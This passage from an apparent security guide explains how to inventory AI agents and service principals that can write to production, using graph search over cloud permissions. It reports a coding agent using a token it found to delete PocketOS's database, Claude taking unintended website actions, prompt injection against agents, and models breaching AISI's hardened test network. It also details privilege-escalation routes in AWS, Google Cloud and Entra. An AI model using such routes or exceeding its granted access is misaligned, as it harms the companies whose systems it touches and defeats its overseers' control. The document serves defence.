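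On either account, PocketOS didn't know that the token could write to production. Asking staff would not have revealed this, because they believed the token was for domains. Somebody would have had to check what Railway let the token do. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. A complete list would also have needed a second entry for the coding agent, which could read the file and so had indirect write access to production while working in staging.

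Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The company had kept separate disaster backups, though the deletion made them appear unavailable. Railway now holds volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours before erasing them, as it already did for volumes deleted through its website (Railway, 2026).

Agents also overstep in less destructive ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking actions on real websites that nobody intended. The impact was minimal in the cases found by then.

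### Why a few missing entries matter

PocketOS lost its database for a weekend because of one unknown token. Even a few gaps in a list make it protect a company less than it seems to.

Suppose the retailer has 200 production writers, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that none is compromised is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. With 50 writers, it is about 22%. In general, for *n* writers that each have a yearly chance *p* of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

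The retailer would therefore gain a good deal by removing 150 writers it didn't need. If it needs all 200, it has to guard them, and gaps in its list start to matter. Suppose its safeguards cut the risk to each listed writer by 90%, to 0.05% a year. If all 200 are listed, the chance of at least one compromise falls to about 10%. If 50 are missing, it falls only to about 28%, and those 50 would account for about three-quarters of the expected compromises.

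The 0.5% is an assumption, chosen for illustration. Other rates give quite different results:

| Assumed yearly chance for each writer | At least one of 50 falls | At least one of 200 falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |

The risk would also vary between identities that can change production. An agent that reads messages from strangers is probably at more risk than a script that copies one file a night, so leaving the agent off the list is worse.

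Independence is the weaker assumption. Writers often share a credential, a supplier or a machine, and Shai-Hulud could take every credential it found on an infected computer. Suppose the retailer's 200 writers fall into ten groups of 20, each group shares one key, and key theft is the only risk. If each key has a 0.5% yearly chance of being stolen, the retailer's yearly chance of any compromise is about 5%, compared with 63% if the writers were independent. But each theft compromises 20 writers, so the average is still one compromised writer a year.

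So the 63% is probably too high for a company whose writers share a lot, and it doesn't measure how bad that company's worst year could be. The list still needs to be complete, because a thief who steals a shared key can use it as any of the 20 writers, including the one that nobody listed.

### Cheap searches for obscure routes

A forgotten identity used to have some protection because an attacker needed hours of tedious, skilled work to find it in a network and might well give up first. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggest that this protection is disappearing.

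AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger controls than the institute's earlier simulation of a weakly defended company, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

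Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI gave the models only one objective, which was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often sign in with the hash alone. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows domains. They formed and tested theories about the hardened services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

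OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that price, an attacker could afford to search the networks of many companies that would never have been worth a week of a skilled person's time.

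Conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI defenders responding to alarms, and one Windows defence for stored credentials was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

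In another respect, Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real company. Zorz notes that it was small and had no real users, no cloud identity providers and none of the clutter that builds up over years. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's email through that kind of clutter. AISI didn't test whether the models could trace permissions through a company's cloud accounts, but this is probably easier than the original research the models did on Zero Energy. A company shouldn't leave an identity off its list on the assumption that nobody will find it.

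### Software flaws that need no stolen identity

The models in Zero Energy began without an account, and attackers often get into real networks through software flaws. If a flaw can give someone control of production, a list of identities may seem to address the wrong problem.

In most cases the damage depends on both the flaw and the identity, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a program can usually do whatever the account it runs under can do. Suppose the retailer's website has a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on its server. The stranger can read the product catalogue if that is all the website's service principal can do, but can also change prices and refund orders if the service principal has those permissions. The retailer may not know about the flaw, but the writer list would show in advance what the service principal can change. The retailer can also look for public-facing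 programs that run under powerful identities, and fix or isolate those first.

The models in AISI's test began by attacking software, but they also needed an identity. Their goal was an administrator's credential, which gives control of the Windows machines. The writer list leaves out human administrators' accounts like this one, so the retailer would also need its ordinary inventory of privileged accounts.

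The objection does hold for flaws in the systems that do the checking. A flaw in the database software might let an attacker change records without a permission check. So might a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines, by giving the attacker direct access to the database server's disk. The writer list would show neither route, so the retailer would have to rely on installing security updates quickly, limiting which machines can reach the database, and keeping backups that an attacker on that server cannot delete.

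## Which permissions amount to production write access

A team listing what can change production has to check what each permission allows, whatever its name suggests, and whether it can be used to gain other permissions. PocketOS's staff believed that their token could only manage web domains, and Cline had given its sorting agent no permission to publish software, but both the token and the agent could be used to reach production.

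### Direct writes

Direct write access to a database includes editing records, altering tables and restoring an old backup over the live copy. In file storage, it includes deleting backups. In infrastructure, it includes changing the servers, networks and encryption keys that the company's programs depend on. Permanently deleting a key makes the data encrypted with it unreadable, even if nobody touches the database.

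Permission to change configuration is easy to overlook because the changes can be small. A single setting may point a web address at another server, open a firewall or determine the price of every product in a shop. Software that customers install, such as Cline's command-line tool, also counts as production.

The team has to look for these permissions in several places. Many databases keep their own accounts, so an identity with no rights in the company's cloud account may still be able to log in to the database and delete all its data. One identity can also have write access in more than one environment. Okta's *The hidden identity crisis powering your AI agents* describes an AWS role that can write to and delete from both development and production. That role belongs on the list even if only a development tool uses it.

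Read literally, the definition covers nearly all software, because nearly every program writes to a log. A company can reasonably leave out an identity whose only write permission is to add log entries. But it shouldn't leave out every identity with add-only permissions, because a program that can only add rows to a table of refunds can still pay out money.

### Write access under another name

Some permissions change nothing in production themselves but let an identity obtain or use write access. The most obvious is the power to change permissions, because an identity that can grant write access can usually grant it to itself. Microsoft warns that an application with the Entra permission AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All can grant more privileges to itself, to other applications or to any user. Midnight Blizzard used this kind of power to give its own applications access to Microsoft's mailboxes.

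An identity can also gain production write access by adding a credential to another identity that has it. Entra's Application.ReadWrite.All lets an application create, read, update and delete applications and service principals. The holder can therefore give an existing application a new credential and sign in as that application. An administrator could miss this because the permission's description says it doesn't allow the management of consent grants. Microsoft cautions that permissions like this let an application "act as other entities, and use the privileges they were granted". A narrower permission, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, allows the same operations only on applications that the holder owns.

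Ownership needs checking as well, because the owner of a service principal can add credentials to it and then sign in as it. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a case from early 2026. Microsoft had created an administrative role for managing AI agents' identities. Its documentation said the role was limited to agents, but people with the role could make themselves owners of other service principals and sign in as those too. Microsoft had finished fixing this by 9 April. Until then, a team that relied on the documentation would have missed any production access available through the role. Silverfort, which sells identity-security products, advises companies to treat privileged service principals as among their most critical assets.

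A secret store is a service that keeps passwords and keys for programs. Reading a secret store changes nothing, but it gives the reader credentials. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, has its own secret store. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to "list" the cluster's Secrets reveals their contents as well as their names. The same guide says that "get" permission on a feature named nodes/proxy lets its holder run commands inside every workload on a machine. A team that dismissed all "get" and "list" permissions as read-only would overlook both risks.

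Merging code adds it to the main copy in a repository, and many companies have a build service that then installs it on live systems automatically. On GitHub, an app with write permission for a repository's contents can merge code there unless the repository's rules prevent it. The app directly changes only the repository, but if nobody checks the code again before it goes live, the app can also change what runs in production. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) reports that at one client, any employee with an account provisioned through Okta could take over critical GitHub repositories and the highly privileged AWS roles that the client used to build and deploy software.

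An identity may also be able to start a program that runs under a stronger identity than its own. On AWS, this requires permission to set up a service and the iam:PassRole permission, which lets an identity hand a role to that service. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no access to its S3 file storage. If she can pass a role with S3 access to a service, the service can use S3 for her.

Google Cloud's equivalent is `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that an identity with this permission can attach a service account to a resource it is allowed to create, such as a virtual machine. Code on that machine can then get credentials for the service account. In Kubernetes, permission to create workloads in a namespace, which is a subdivision of a cluster, is enough by itself. It implicitly gives an identity the access of every service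 account in that namespace.

Activity logs are a poor source for finding these permissions. AWS's log has no separate entry for passing a role, because PassRole is a permission and not an action. An investigator has to find the entry for creating or modifying the resource that received the role. If the identity has never used the permission, that entry doesn't exist, even though the policies still grant the permission.

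Some permissions also grant more access than their names suggest. For example, a holder of Google's iam.serviceAccounts.signBlob can use it to get an access token for the service account, as well as to sign files. Even a search for the right names may miss some access, because some Google services used to let users attach service accounts without the actAs permission. Google Cloud says this might have given those users "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

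### The list as a graph

An agent might be able to read one identity's credential, use that identity to add a credential to a second, and use the second to write to the database. To follow chains like this reliably, a team can treat its identities and resources as the nodes of a graph, with an edge from *x* to *y* if *x* can change *y* or act as *y*. Acting as an identity includes deciding what it does, as when someone who merges code decides what the build service installs. Read access creates an edge only if the identity can read a credential.

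A production writer is any agent or service principal with a path to a production resource. A path is a chain of one or more edges that all point the same way. Write access is direct if the path has one edge and indirect if it has more.

The patent *Compositional reasoning techniques for role reachability analyses in identity systems* covers software that works out which cloud roles can lead to which others. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines an attack path as a chain of privileges and user behaviours that an attacker can abuse.

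People's accounts belong in the graph even though the writer list leaves them out, because a path can run through them. An agent that can reset an administrator's password can reach whatever the administrator can.

The search for writers runs backwards from production:

1. Mark every production resource and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first node out of the queue and find every edge that points to it.
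3. If the node at the start of an edge has no mark yet, mark it and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The marked agents and service principals are the writer list.

No node enters the queue twice, so the search follows each edge at most once. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, or O(|V| + |E|). Searching forwards from each identity would produce the same list but could repeat almost all of the work every time. For a graph with 10,000 nodes, nearly all of them identities, and 200,000 edges, the backward search takes at most about 210,000 steps, while the forward searches could take about 2 billion.

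Giving a secret store its own node can reduce the number of edges in the graph. If 100 identities can read a store that holds credentials for 50 others, drawing an edge from every reader to each of those 50 takes 5,000 edges. Connecting them through a node for the store takes only 150, with 100 edges leading in and 50 leading out. The edges leading in then mean "can read", and the team can safely count them here only because the store contains credentials.

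The search itself is quick on an ordinary computer. Most of the effort goes into collecting the records and working out which edges exist.

### An example with six identities

Suppose a small software company's production systems are a billing database and a website. Six software identities are connected to them in some way. The company's support agent, unlike the retailer's, has no permission to write to a production database.

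| Identity | What it can do | Edges lead to | Fewest steps to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service | Change records in the billing database | Billing database | 1 |
| Deployer | Install new code on the website | Website | 1 |
| Support agent | Read the secret store holding the billing service's credential | Billing service | 2 |
| Coding agent | Merge code that the deployer installs | Deployer | 2 |
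| Directory application | Add a credential to any identity | The other five identities | 2 |
| Reporting service | Read the billing database | Nothing | No path |

A filter for direct writes finds two writers, the billing service and the deployer. The backward search marks the same two first, then checks the edges that point to them. It adds three writers: the support agent, which has an edge to the billing service; the coding agent, which has an edge to the deployer; and the directory application, which has edges to both. Nothing unmarked points to any of those three, so the search stops with five writers.

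By then the search has checked eight of the nine edges. The ninth runs from the directory application to the reporting service, which the search never reaches because that service has no outgoing edges.

The three writers that the filter missed, including both AI agents, have no permissions on the billing database or the website, so they don't appear in either system's access settings.

A single new edge can change the result. If an engineer saves the directory application's credential in a file that the reporting service can read, all six identities gain write access, even though the reporting service's own permission on the billing database is still read-only.

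### Edges that depend on conditions

Many permissions apply only under certain conditions. An agent may need a person's approval before it merges code, a database may accept a service principal only from the company's own network, or a role may expire after an hour. The team can label each such edge with its condition and run the search twice, once with all the conditional edges and once without them. Identities found in both searches can write to production whether or not the conditions are met. Those found only in the first search can do so only if at least one condition is met or isn't enforced.

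If a person must approve every merge in the six-identity example, the first search still finds five writers, but the second finds four because it no longer includes the coding agent. The agent should stay on the list, with the approval requirement noted beside it, because the approver may approve a bad change.

How much a condition helps depends on the attack. A network restriction stops an attacker from using a stolen certificate outside the allowed network, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, because the misled agent is already on that network. A time limit shortens how long an attacker can use a stolen credential. It helps less if the agent gets new access for each task and the attacker's text arrives as part of the task.

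Human approval can stop both kinds of attack if the approver understands the change and has time to read it. But if the agent can approve its own request or switch off the approval rule, the team should treat the edge as unconditional. If a second agent gives the approval, neither agent can merge code alone, but an attacker who misleads both can merge code through them. A graph in which each edge starts from one identity does not naturally show this. The simplest fix is to draw an edge from each agent and note on each edge that the other agent is also required.

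A path with several conditions works only if an attacker can satisfy them all. *Analysis of role reachability using policy complements*, another patent, describes software that follows a path from role to role and collects the conditions on tags, which are labels that access policies can check. If the first step requires the tag "test", the second requires "live", and nothing can change the tag between them, the path doesn't exist. Time limits seldom rule out a path this way, because an agent that can read a credential only during the day may still be able to use it at night.

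### Explicit denials

An administrator can also write a rule that forbids an action, and on AWS and Google Cloud this generally overrides any permission to do it. The team should apply these rules before drawing the edges. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free tool that does this for AWS. It collects permissions for BloodHound, SpecterOps' software for mapping attackers' routes, and draws an edge only if the organisation-wide policies and the limits on individual identities don't block the permission.

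A deny rule blocks one permission but leaves the identity's other permissions in place. If the software company denied its support agent access to the billing database, the agent could still read the billing service's credential and use it to query the database. The rule would allow the request because it would appear to come from the billing service. A deny rule also does little to restrain an identity that has permission to delete it.

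Sometimes a company can't use a deny policy to block the permission it wants to block. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud-security products, counts about 12,000 permissions in Google Cloud and says administrators can name only about 5,000 of them in a deny policy. It also says Google has been slowly closing the gap, so deny policies may cover more permissions now.

### Tools that compute effective access

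Effective access is what an identity can do once the platform has combined all the policies that apply to it. AWS, Google and SpecterOps each offer a tool that determines part of this access, but none would produce the complete list for a company that uses several platforms.

#### AWS IAM Access Analyzer

In June 2025, AWS extended IAM Access Analyzer to show who inside an organisation can reach its most important resources (AWS, 2025). The customer chooses the resources, and the tool reports each user or role that can reach them. According to *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool takes into account resource policies, identity policies and organisation-wide limits. It suits a writer list well because it starts from the resource.

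The main gap in IAM Access Analyzer's internal access checks is that they cover only six resource types. AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and tables and change streams in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. A snapshot is a saved copy, so the checks can show who has access to a copy of a relational database but not who can change the live one. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* includes secrets and roles only in the checks for external access.

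If the software company kept its billing records in a DynamoDB table, the tool would find the billing service but not the support agent, whose only relevant permission is on a secret. Organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles combined can't use the internal findings.

To find outside access, AWS translates each policy into logical statements and uses a solver to work out what access the policy allows, whether or not anybody has used it. In the rare cases where AWS can't determine whether a policy allows access, it reports the access anyway. For a list of production writers, a false alarm is better than an omission, because a false alarm may take a few minutes to check, while a missed writer may stay hidden for years.

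#### Google's Policy Analyzer

Policy Analyzer can show, for example, who can delete a particular storage bucket. Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* includes agent identities among those it covers. The tool reads only allow policies, so its results include permissions that a deny policy blocks.

The tool also leaves out access granted through Kubernetes' own permissions or storage access control lists. These gaps are worse than the false alarms because they hide identities that can write to production.

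The tool handles conditions much like the two searches described above. It reports access if the condition is met, reports it as "CONDITIONAL" if it can't determine whether the condition is met, and omits it if the condition is not met. A team that asks who can write at 7 p.m. will miss an identity that can write only in the morning, so the team should leave the time out of the query.

Policy Analyzer can also find identities that can impersonate a service account, but only through the API and the command line. It checks who holds any of six permissions, including actAs and signBlob, on the service accounts it has already found. This covers identities one step removed from the accounts with direct access, so the team would have to run the query again on the new results to trace a longer chain.

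A query limited to one project misses permissions that the project inherits from the organisation above it. When the tool lists a group's individual members, it stops at 1,000. Each organisation gets 20 free queries a day, which a team checking many resources could quickly use up.

#### BloodHound

BloodHound comes closest to the backward search because it follows paths through several identities and across platforms. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that BloodHound follows an edge only if the identity at the start can take enough control of the one at the end to use the second identity's own edges. Permission to read secrets from a Microsoft key vault or add a secret to an application qualifies.

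BloodHound also handles permissions that are dangerous only in combination. In Active Directory, an identity with both GetChanges and GetChangesAll can copy the directory's credentials. BloodHound doesn't follow either permission alone, but adds a new edge when an identity has both. A team building its own graph needs a similar rule for AWS, where PassRole is useful only to an identity that can also set up something to receive the role.

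BloodHound's coverage is also limited. In July 2026, SpecterOps (2026) added support for AWS and for Microsoft's agent identities to the commercial edition, which already covered Active Directory, Entra, Okta, GitHub and Jamf, a system for managing Apple computers. Google Cloud is not among them. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) lists the ten AWS services that the edition covered at launch. They include file storage, virtual machines and encryption keys, but not AWS's secret store, Secrets Manager, or its main database services. BloodHound could therefore miss both the support agent's route to the billing credential and the billing service's access to the database.

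Customers can fill some of these gaps themselves. SpecterOps' *BloodHound 9.0* (2026) describes how to define new node and edge types and write collectors for other platforms. For the client whose employees could reach powerful AWS roles through Okta and GitHub, a tool that covered only one of the three platforms would have shown only part of the path.

### Whether almost everything becomes a writer

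One objection to including indirect access is that the list would soon contain nearly every identity in the company, making it useless because staff can't guard everything especially closely. There is some evidence for this. Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer directories it examined. Just over half of the directories contained agent identities, and almost half of those directories had more than 100.

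The length of the list depends heavily on how many identities can act as others. Suppose a company has 10,000 identities, 50 of which can write to production directly, and permissions to act as another identity are distributed at random. If an average of 0.5 other identities can act as each one, about 25 more can act as the 50 direct writers, about 12 can act as those 25, and so on, for a total of about 100 writers. If the average is 2, the list grows to about 8,000. For an average of *c* above 1, the share of identities on the list, *s*, is roughly the positive solution of *s* = 1 − e^(−*cs*), which is 0.80 when *c* is 2.

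Real permissions aren't random, so the average number of edges per identity can mislead. The software company's directory application has an edge to every other identity, which raises the average by almost one but adds only the application itself to the list. The number of identities that can act as the directory application affects the length of the list far more. A company can run the search to find out which of its own identities belong on the list.

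If the list is too long, the team can be stricter about what counts as an edge. BloodHound's rule is a good starting point because it requires real control. An agent that can email an administrator might persuade them to do something, but it doesn't control their account, so it gets no edge.

Prompt injection is harder to classify, because any program that can send text to an agent might influence what the agent does. It is more useful to record on the agent's entry that it reads messages from strangers than to add an edge from every such program. Otherwise, every program that forwards an email or files a ticket would have an edge to the retailer's support agent. The company's mail server would then count as a production writer, even though somebody who took it over would have little more influence over the agent than any customer with an email account.

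This reasoning is weaker for an agent that reads only internal documents, because outsiders can't edit them. The team may want to add an edge between such an agent and any program that can edit those documents, particularly if few programs can. It should always add an edge when one agent can assign tasks to another, since the second agent is supposed to carry them out.

The cut-off could also be the length of the path. A white paper published by Google Cloud Community on securing Microsoft's cloud puts a role in its highest-risk category if the role gives ultimate control of the identity system or the infrastructure, or leads directly to a role that does. It also takes into account how much of the organisation the role covers. According to the paper, Microsoft's own "privileged" label reflects neither the role's scope nor its possible paths to other roles. This test is a sensible way to choose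 which administrators need dedicated machines, but it would omit an identity two steps away from a role with ultimate control. Like Tier Zero, it would also omit the retailer's support agent.

Path length is a poor guide to how difficult an attack is. Cline's sorting agent was two steps from the published software, and somebody used that route within days of Khan describing it. AISI's results suggest that a third or fourth step may not deter an attacker either. The number of steps is still worth recording because it can help a team decide which entries to check first.

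The safest way to shorten the list is to search from fewer resources, such as the top three systems on the crown-jewel list, while still following every path to them. If that search still returns most of the company's identities, the paths probably run through a few powerful identities, such as the directory application, and trimming the list would hide that problem.

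## How to find every agent and service principal

A backward search from production can follow only the permissions the team has collected, and no single system holds them all. The retailer's identity directory would list the support agent's service principal, but the nightly script's database login might exist only in the database, and the delivery firm's API key only in a configuration file. The team has to export records from several kinds of system and join them, and can then estimate how many writers it has missed.

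### Identity directories

A directory is a good place to start because it includes identities that nobody remembers creating. In Entra, the team should export every service principal with its credentials, owners and permissions. Microsoft lists four ways to give an agent a permission directly: an application permission, a delegated permission, group membership, or a directory role. An export of application permissions alone would miss an agent that can write to production through its membership in a group. The team also needs to export roles on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, separately.

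The team should include disabled identities. A disabled agent can't get new tokens, but Microsoft warns that it keeps its permissions and can use them again without new approval if anyone re-enables it.

Agents are harder to pick out because, before Microsoft introduced agent identities, companies built them on ordinary service principals and on managed identities, which are service principals whose credentials Azure manages. Microsoft's *Inventory workload identities with agent-like behavior* recommends classifying these older identities by what they do, looking for ones that work without a person, reach sensitive resources, communicate across services, and hold elevated or persistent permissions. A managed identity with broad access that several resources share probably qualifies as an agent, while one that belongs to a single resource and is deleted with it may not.

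A backup job could show all of these signs without containing an AI model, so somebody has to look at the code or ask the people who run it. If they misclassify the identity, it will stay on the writer list, but the list might not show that it acts on text from strangers.

Filtering service principals by tag is a quicker way to find agents made with Microsoft's own tools. According to Topedia's *Get insights into Microsoft Entra Agent ID apps with Microsoft Graph*, Entra's filter for agents fetches the first 100 service principals with a tag that starts with "power-virtual-agents-" or equals "AgenticInstance" or "AgenticApp". A script can run the same query and fetch the rest. The query probably won't find agents that the company wrote itself and ran on ordinary service principals.

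### Cloud accounts and Kubernetes clusters

On AWS, one command exports an account's users, groups, roles and identity policies, and the team must run it for every account. The export includes each role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, often including outside suppliers. It omits policies attached to resources, such as a storage bucket policy that lets a supplier write to the bucket, so the team has to collect those service by service.

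On Google Cloud, Tech Jacks Solutions recommends exporting each project's access policy to a file and keeping a timestamped copy. The team also needs the organisation's and folders' policies, because projects inherit permissions from them. These policies can reveal identities that are missing from a project's list of service accounts, including accounts that Google creates and manages for its own services. One of these is a default account that agents on Google's hosting platform can run under.

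In a Kubernetes cluster, the team should export the service accounts, the roles, the bindings that attach roles to identities, and the workload definitions, which show the service account each workload runs under. Kubernetes has no list of outside users, so a deployment tool that signs in with a certificate appears in the export only if a binding names it or its group. A single binding can also cover every service account in the cluster, so a search for one account's name would miss the permissions it holds through that binding.

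A program in a cluster may also be able to assume a cloud role, and a cloud role may be able to administer the cluster. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the link from a program to its cloud role may be an annotation on the service account or a separate record in AWS. A team that exported only the cluster's data would miss the links recorded in AWS.

### Code hosts and deployment pipelines

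On GitHub, the team should export the installed apps and their permissions, the keys that give access to single repositories, the names of the secrets that build jobs use, and the workflow files that define those jobs. Together these show what can merge code and what happens to the code afterwards. The workflow files are needed because permissions don't show every way one job can affect another. For example, Cline's sorting agent reached the publishing job through a shared cache, which doesn't appear in any list of permissions.

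GitHub displays a secret's name but not its value. A secret called "PROD_KEY" might belong to a powerful identity or to one deleted years ago, so the team has to match it with records elsewhere. An organisation's owners can see the newer, narrower kind of personal token that staff create, but they generally can't list the older "classic" tokens unless the organisation uses single sign-on.

A build job may also reach the cloud without a stored secret. GitHub can issue the job a signed token, and AWS lets the job assume a role if the role's trust policy accepts tokens from that repository. This is safer than keeping a long-lived key, but GitHub's list of secrets will not show this access. The team has to find the trust policy on AWS and check how many repositories and branches it accepts. Deployment tools that run outside the code host store their own credentials, so they need separate exports.

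### Databases with their own accounts

The team should export each database's accounts, the roles they belong to and the permissions on its tables. Table permissions alone don't show every account that can change a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a "superuser" account can change any table without being granted permission on it. A stored function can also run with its owner's rights, so an account that can't edit the refunds table may be able to call a function that does.

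Many programs may log in to a database with the same account, and the database will list only the account. The retailer would have to search its servers, secret stores and configuration files for the account's credentials to learn which programs use it. PostgreSQL doesn't store the time of an account's last login, so the export doesn't show which accounts are dormant.

### Applications that employees connect

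An employee who tries a new AI tool often clicks a button that lets the tool read or change things on their behalf. Entra, Google Workspace, Salesforce and GitHub each keep a record of these consents. Entra's record shows whether a permission was approved by an administrator for everybody or by one user.

Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites. An employee adopted an AI tool and gave it too much access. Malware later compromised the tool's maker, and the attacker used the trusted token to get into Vercel's internal systems and customer environments. This could have happened even if all of Vercel's own software identities were in order.

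A consent record shows what the user allowed the application to do but not what the user has access to. Consent to "Edit files" is a small risk when it comes from a trainee, but it may give the application write access to production if the user is an engineer who can edit deployment files. The team therefore has to check each consent record against the user's own permissions. It will still miss employees who paste an API key into an outside service, because that leaves no consent record. Searching outgoing payments and web traffic for unfamiliar AI services may find some of these cases.

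### Agent-building platforms

Platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let staff build agents with little or no code. The team should export each agent, its tools, and the account that each tool uses. If that account belongs to the agent's author, everyone who uses the agent acts with the author's access.

Microsoft keeps its records of agents in more than one place. According to Microsoft, the Entra admin centre shows agents that have an Entra agent identity, while a separate product, Agent 365, has the fuller inventory that includes agents without one. According to documentation written while Entra's agent registry was in preview, "registry-only" agents have no associated Entra identity, and an agent appears in the registry only after somebody publishes it there. An empty registry is therefore not evidence that a company has no agents. The team has to find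 out how each registry-only agent signs in.

Several agents can also share one identity. In a 2025 discussion on Microsoft's community site, users found that the directory listed a single managed identity for a project in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft tool for building agents, but didn't list the agents inside the project. One user quoted documentation stating that agents in the same project share access to the same resources. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio used ordinary service principals. Microsoft offers no automatic way to convert these, so a company has to recreate each agent by hand and then retire the old identity.

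### Agents on staff computers

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may have no identity of its own, in which case the directory shows only the engineer. The agent uses any account the engineer has signed in to and any credential it can find in the files.

Finding these agents requires an inventory of the computers themselves. Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents* uses a browser plug-in to find AI tools that employees use on the web. To find local agents, it connects to CrowdStrike Falcon, a security program that runs on company computers. This connection also finds MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. Okta sells this service, but a company could collect much of the same information with the software it already uses to manage laptops.

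The team should also look for credentials on those computers, including cloud logins, keys for servers, Kubernetes configuration files and tokens in project folders. PocketOS's agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. It is safest to assume that a coding agent can do anything its user can do from that machine. If 40 of the retailer's engineers can change production from their laptops and each runs a coding agent, the list gains 40 writers.

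This search will miss personal computers that the company doesn't manage. It may also miss temporary development machines in the cloud, which can start and disappear between scans.

### Joining the records

The exports are separate lists, so the team has to join them by matching each credential to an identity, each identity to the agents and programs that use it, and each agent or program to an owner.

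For the retailer's support agent, the team could start with the certificate. The directory lists the certificate's fingerprint under a service principal, whose ID appears in the customer database's permissions and the support agent's settings. The agent's record lists the support manager as its owner. If any of these records is missing, the team won't know what the certificate is for, or won't know what the agent can access.

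These joins should use IDs because names can be missing or reused. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use the Microsoft Graph to Report Service Principal Sign-In Activity* (2024) describes a script for sign-in records that don't contain the application's name. The script fetches every service principal, builds a table of application IDs and names, and uses the table to label the sign-ins. If a company deletes an agent on Google Cloud and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and configuration, Google Cloud gives the replacement a new identity, and the old permissions don't apply to it. A join by name would wrongly attribute the old agent's access to the new one.

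Credentials are the hardest records to match because most systems don't reveal them. Some credentials include a part that is safe to share, such as the public ID of an AWS access key, which the team can search for in code and configuration files. For other secrets, the team can compute a keyed hash of each copy and compare the hashes to find programs that hold the same secret, without anyone having to write it down.

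There are places to search besides code. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, reports that 43% of the exposed secrets in the study were in places such as build logs, project-management tools and chat. Cabra works for Entro, which sells software for finding exposed secrets.

In Microsoft's scheme for agents, a sponsor decides whether the business still needs the agent, and an owner handles technical operations and incidents. Microsoft says Entra's list of agents has columns available for both. For older software, the team may have to look at who created the identity, who last changed the code or whose budget pays for the server. It should then check the name against current staff records. Veza (2025), another seller of identity products, found 824,000 accounts, or 8% of those it analysed, that still had access but no human owner in the company's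 HR system.

### Shared keys and borrowed accounts

Suppose the retailer's support agent, a refunds agent and the nightly script all use one API key for the payment system. The payment system logs every refund under that key, so the team can trace the key to the three programs but can't tell from the log which one issued a particular refund. Network addresses may distinguish them if they run on different machines, but not if all three run in the same cluster.

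The team can list all three programs without solving this, because all three are production writers with the same access. But the team must search for every copy of the key, because the payment system can't show whether a fourth program also has one.

Letting an agent use a person's account is worse, because the agent then does not appear in any list of software identities. If an agent signs in with the support supervisor's password, the directory has no service principal to export, and the log records the agent's actions under the supervisor's name. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in its survey could not clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity. In a survey it ran with Aembit, which sells access management for software, the Cloud Security Alliance also found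 that most agents do not operate as distinct identities.

One agent can also look like many. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, each with its own short-lived certificate. Listing every instance would make the other entries in the inventory hard to find. A single entry for the configuration is enough if all the instances have the same permissions.

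### What per-agent identities change

Microsoft and Google now offer identities designed for single agents, which makes most of the joining easier. Microsoft says the logs for its version record the agent as the actor and show which blueprint it came from. The sign-in logs also distinguish among the blueprint, the agent and any user account the agent has. Every agent identity needs a sponsor, which gives a starting point for finding somebody responsible.

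An exported list of an agent's own grants leaves out any delegated permissions the agent inherits from its blueprint. Credentials belong to the blueprint, so the team should match each one to its blueprint and then to every agent under it. Microsoft notes that some of its APIs can't filter ownership records for agent identities, so a script has to fetch all the records and then pick out the agents.

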